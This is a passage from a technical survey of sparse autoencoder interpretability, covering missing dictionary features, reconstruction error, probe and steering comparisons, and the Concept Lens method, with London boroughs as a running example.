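The formula closely matched all 30 artificial cases that the team tested, but this check compared the same two options that the team had used to derive the formula. SAEs that the team trained roughly matched it in 12 of 16 cases. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, families of nouns showed the predicted pattern, including families set aside for testing. However, the team developed the measure for this test after finding that its preregistered measure mostly reflected family size. The team also argues that hedging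 can't explain the pattern because encoder and decoder directions were very similar (median cosine similarity 0.94). That argument fails if *Feature Hedging* is right that hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

The design of the dictionary probably matters as much as its size. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka dictionaries improved or stayed the same on almost every test, while other designs often got worse. Shi and colleagues report that absorption increases with dictionary size, except in Matryoshka dictionaries. But these tests mostly involve fairly common concepts, so they don't show that Matryoshka dictionaries are better at finding rare ones.

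### Telling the causes apart

Using a larger dictionary is a poor test on its own because it changes several things at once. The table lists more specific tests for concepts that seem to have no feature or an unreliable one.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The search overlooked the feature | Measure every feature's precision and recall on varied texts about the concept, using all tokens | One feature scores well |
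| The SAE saw too few examples | Train longer on the same mixture of text, with the same number of features | A feature appears |
| The dictionary has too few live features | Add features but keep the same mixture of text | A feature appears, and related features lose the part of the concept they contained |
| The model represents the concept indistinctly | Train the SAE on text that mentions the concept much more often | Still no feature appears |
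| A specific feature has absorbed a general one | Ablate the specific feature with and without the general concept's direction | Only the version with that direction affects the model's use of the general concept |
| Common continuous concepts take up the new features | Enlarge the dictionary several times and count the concepts it covers | The count grows more slowly than the number of live features, and many new directions lie close to old ones |

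Chance can also determine whether a concept gets a feature, so each test should use several seeds. For tests that enlarge the dictionary, the stitching method described earlier can help show whether the added features contain anything new.

The London boroughs would make a good first test. One could count how often each borough's name occurs in the SAE's training text and compare the 60% that have features with the rest. If the boroughs without features are mostly the least mentioned, the dictionary probably had too few live features or was trained on too few examples. If a frequently mentioned borough such as Westminster has no feature while several less mentioned ones do, a mistake in the search or an unlucky random seed is more likely.

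## What a model still represents when a feature is missing

Templeton and colleagues found no feature for some London boroughs, but Claude 3 Sonnet can name streets in them, so it must hold the information. A dictionary can therefore lack a feature for a concept that the model represents. The model could represent the concept through several broader features together, or the information could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

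### Combinations of broader features

Suppose a dictionary has no feature for New York City, but has one for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. The table gives invented activations.

| Place | Large non-capital city | In New York state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Albany | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Buffalo | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

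A threshold of 1.5 on the sum picks out New York City, much as "success + grumpy" picks out jealousy in CLIP.

A model also needs fewer concepts if it can combine them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a model would need an impractically large number of concepts if it had a separate one for every word in every grammatical position. They propose that models instead have one vector for each word and one for each position. To record that "actor" is the subject, a model would multiply every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the position's vector. It would then add up the results for all the words in the sentence.

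Zhang and McCoy studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. These words allow up to 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, but only 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 pairs of a word and a position. They trained a small encoder to predict a model's activations from the three pairs in each sentence. It explained over 90% of the variance in three models that turn text into vectors for search and comparison, and over 60% in three language models. A dictionary with no feature for a particular sentence could therefore still contain most of what is needed to identify it.

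Even when the sum predicts a model's activations well, the model may not use that sum. Zhang and McCoy had better evidence that small networks do use it when they copy or reverse a sequence of digits. When they replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the networks still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time.

One could test New York City in a similar way. The prompts should describe the city without naming it and ask for something specific to it, such as its number of boroughs. Three interventions would then help:

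- **Exchange one feature.** On a prompt about Los Angeles, switch off the feature for California and switch on the one for New York state. If the model now answers "five", later layers use the combination. The same change on a prompt about a small Californian town should not have this effect.
- **Ablate the features singly and together.** If the model needs both, removing either one should do nearly as much damage as removing both. If removing both does little damage, the model has another source of information about the city.
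- **Remove the reconstruction error.** Run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction alone. If it can no longer answer, some of the information it needed was outside the dictionary's features.

The third test is necessary because steering experiments usually add the reconstruction error back after changing a feature. The first two tests would then leave any information in the error unchanged.

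### Information in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between the activations and the dictionary's version of them, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations and looked for the matrix **B** that best predicts the error from the activations:

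$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{n}$$

They call **Bx** the linear error and **n** the nonlinear error. (They also allowed a constant offset, which the formula leaves out.)

A dictionary with missing features can easily produce linear error. Suppose activations have two coordinates, (*a*, *b*), and the dictionary reconstructs the first perfectly but has no feature for the second. The error is then (0, *b*), which a matrix can predict exactly from the activations. Nonlinear error can come from the SAE's calculations. In the earlier example with anger and sadness, the SAE dropped any emotion weaker than 0.1 and subtracted 0.1 from any stronger one. The error therefore rises with the emotion's strength until it reaches 0.1 and then stays there, which no linear function does.

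The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and its share was smaller for larger dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activations typically explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers.

Engels and colleagues also fitted curves to show how the error changes with dictionary size. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, the unexplained share of the variance was

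$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where *W* is the number of features. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122. The next table shows what these curves imply, in per cent of the total variance.

| Features | Unexplained | Part that shrinks as the dictionary grows | Linear part that remains | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
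| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that the dictionary hasn't yet learned. If a borough has its own direction but no feature, one would expect to find that direction in this part. The last row assumes that the trends continue for much larger dictionaries, but they may not. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly as dictionaries grew.

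The team suspects that most of the nonlinear error is inaccuracy introduced by the SAE. To test this, they trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, whose features were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These results fit the team's suspicion, but the differences are modest, and one might expect a larger gap if the nonlinear error contained no concepts at all.

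Choosing the activations with a better method, while keeping the same decoder directions, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%. It hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder does not seem to be the main cause of that part.

Engels and colleagues found that replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model worse at predicting text. When they added back one part of the reconstruction error at a time, each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. Adding back the nonlinear part would help even if it only corrected the SAE's mistakes, so this result doesn't show that both parts contain missing concepts.

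To find out whether the error contains a particular concept, one can use a linear probe. If **w** is the probe's list of weights, its score divides exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$$

Suppose a probe for Hackney gives a score of 2.0 on a text about the borough, with 0.5 coming from the dictionary's reconstruction and 1.5 from the reconstruction error. Three quarters of the score then comes from activity that the dictionary leaves out.

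### Probes on features and on activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares probes trained on dictionary features with probes trained on the original activations. It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether a tweet is happy and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The dictionary-feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The probes on the original activations were five standard kinds of classifier.

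When many methods are compared, one may score best on the test data by luck. The team therefore chose the best method for each task using separate validation data, and only then measured its AUC on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

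Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when trained on as few as two examples, on very unequal classes, or on data with up to half the labels wrong. They had expected dictionaries to be most useful when the training data is poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit noise.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest activation over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes beat the baseline 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes on the last token. But the baseline still used only the last token, and when it could also use all the tokens, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this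 as a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the team found a stronger baseline.

SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts because it did not fire on the French phrase. Someone searching only French text for a living-room feature would have missed this one and might have concluded that the model lacked the concept.

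These comparisons don't show that the features are meaningless. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. SAE probes could outperform probes trained on the activations only if the features made the information easier to learn from.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar test with a concept that matters for safety, whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training prompts.

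A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single dictionary feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Probes that combined five or more features closed most of the gap, but still did worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the best single feature and the linear probe.

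Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction. On familiar prompts, these probes had an AUC only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On new prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. The reconstruction therefore contained most, but not all, of the information about harmful intent.

The team could not say why no single feature matched the probe. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case no feature is missing and the probe may combine many other concepts, such as danger, violence and typical signs of a jailbreak. Or the model may have a single direction for harmful intent that the dictionary failed to learn. The team nevertheless decided to lower the priority of basic SAE research, partly because other groups had reported similar results.

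### Comparisons of steering methods

A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for changing the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer. The supervised methods used 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. One of these methods takes the difference between the average activations of the two halves, much as was done for the emotion vectors.

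In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, and a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly and ignoring the instruction.

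Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. The simple difference between averages did better than SAE features at both steering and detection, and was among the best methods for detection.

However, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels of the dictionaries' own features, so every concept was supposed to have a feature. Some of the poor results may reflect wrong labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by relabelling features in Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".

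They matched each feature with tags by F1, adjusted for how common each tag is. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match, they chose a steering strength from 20 values. With these changes, SAE steering came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a widely used form of finetuning that needs little compute, although prompting was still better.

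This is good evidence that bad labels made features look worse at steering than they are. But the comparison favours SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts with the best-matching features, whereas AxBench drew its concepts from a long list without checking how well features matched them. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also has to start from a feature, so it can't help with a concept that has none.

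### Directions for concepts stated in words

Finding a concept's direction from the difference between averages requires examples with and without the concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduced Concept Lens, a method that can derive a direction from the concept's name alone.

The method puts the name into a fixed prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The statement about Paris is the same every time, so any difference in the activations on its tokens must come from the concept. The direction for concept *C* is

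$$\mathbf{v}_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\left(\mathbf{h}_t(C) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_t\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t(C)$ is the activation vector at token *t* of the statement, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the usual activation vector at that token, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. A further step converts the direction for use in other layers.

To check that such directions belong to the right concept, Gong and colleagues used 500 words that are normally single tokens, for which an existing method gives a direction. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a direction from the pieces. In each of five models, the nearest of the 500 known directions was the correct one for 98.0% to 99.8% of the words. When they instead used the first piece's direction, or the average of the two pieces' directions, the match was correct at most 66.8% of the time.

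The models then received 2,400 incomplete sentences that each hint at an unnamed concept. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent the unnamed concept, a black hole. Concept Lens proposes concepts, derives a direction for each and ranks them by how well they match the model's activations. The right concept was in the top ten for an average of 36.6% or 54.5% of the sentences, depending on which existing method supplied the clues for the proposals. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts achieved 21.7%.

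Most failures occurred because the right concept was not among the proposed candidates. When the team added it, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the sentences, depending on the model and the source of the clues. These figures are somewhat inflated because a concept counted if it reached the top ten in any one of the several layers examined.

Gong and colleagues also swapped one concept's direction for another's while the model was running. Its answers shifted towards those that fit the new concept, which is evidence that the model uses these directions.

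One could apply the same test to a borough without a feature by deriving a direction for Hackney, checking that it matches the activations on a description that doesn't name the borough, and then replacing it with the direction for Westminster. Without such checks, the direction would mean little, because the method returns one for any phrase, including a made-up name. Like the emotion vectors, these directions also can't show how many units a concept occupies, because there is one per name.

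### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

Most probing and steering methods require someone to choose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this explains the poor results for SAEs. In their view, dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. For example, a researcher might ask which topics make people click on a headline, or what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A probe can't answer such questions directly, because someone must first decide what it should detect.

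While preparing their prompts, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

Ordinary probes can sometimes reveal the same pattern as a dictionary feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found a dictionary feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. When the team ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. Training such a probe requires two labelled groups of texts, but researchers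 don't have to guess beforehand how the groups differ. Dictionaries have a clearer advantage when there are no groups to compare.

Peng and colleagues are probably right that detection and steering are the wrong tests for a discovery tool. But missing features are a more serious problem for discovery than for detection, because someone looking for unknown concepts gets no warning that a feature is missing. Someone who wants to detect a known concept, such as Hackney, can see that it has no feature and train a probe instead.

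### Information that the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *u* and *v*, and every later layer reads only *u*. If *v* is 1 for texts about Hackney and 0 for all others, a probe will detect Hackney perfectly, but setting *v* to zero will never change the output.

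To test whether the model uses the information, one can remove the probe's direction from the activations. If **w** has length 1, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$$

If removing **w** makes the model fail on questions about Hackney but not about other boroughs, and removing random directions does not, the model probably uses something along **w**. That could still be a mixture of several concepts, as with harmful intent. If nothing changes, the model may have a backup elsewhere. Exchanging one concept for another is often more informative than removing it, because the experimenter can predict a specific new answer, while a wrong answer after a removal might only mean that the model is damaged.

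A failed probe does not prove that the model lacks the information either. It may be in another layer or at another token, or a linear classifier may be unable to read it, as in the earlier example of sadness and joy in superposition.

The table lists what one can conclude from common patterns of evidence. "Feature" means a search found a dictionary feature for the concept, and "probe" means a linear probe detects it on new texts. "Ablation" means removing the feature's direction, or the probe's if there is no feature, specifically harms the model's use of the concept. "Behaviour" means the model's answers show knowledge of the concept. A dash means nobody has run the test.

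| Feature | Probe | Ablation | Behaviour | What follows | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Yes | The model represents the concept in some form | That the concept has no direction, or that it has one the dictionary missed |
| No | Yes | – | Yes | The activations contain the information | That the model uses it in this form |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses information along the probe's direction | That this direction is a single concept for the model |
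| No | Yes | No | Yes | The model can manage without this direction | That it never uses the direction, since it may have a backup |
| No | Yes | No | No | Someone can read the concept from the activations | That the model has or uses the concept |
| No | No | – | Yes | This probe can't read the concept at this layer and token | That the information is absent there or elsewhere in the model |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The feature can serve as a detector on texts like those in the test | That the model depends on it |
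| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature's direction | That no other units carry the concept, or that the feature fires in every context |
| No | No | – | No | These tests give no evidence of the concept | That the model lacks it, since other prompts might reveal it |
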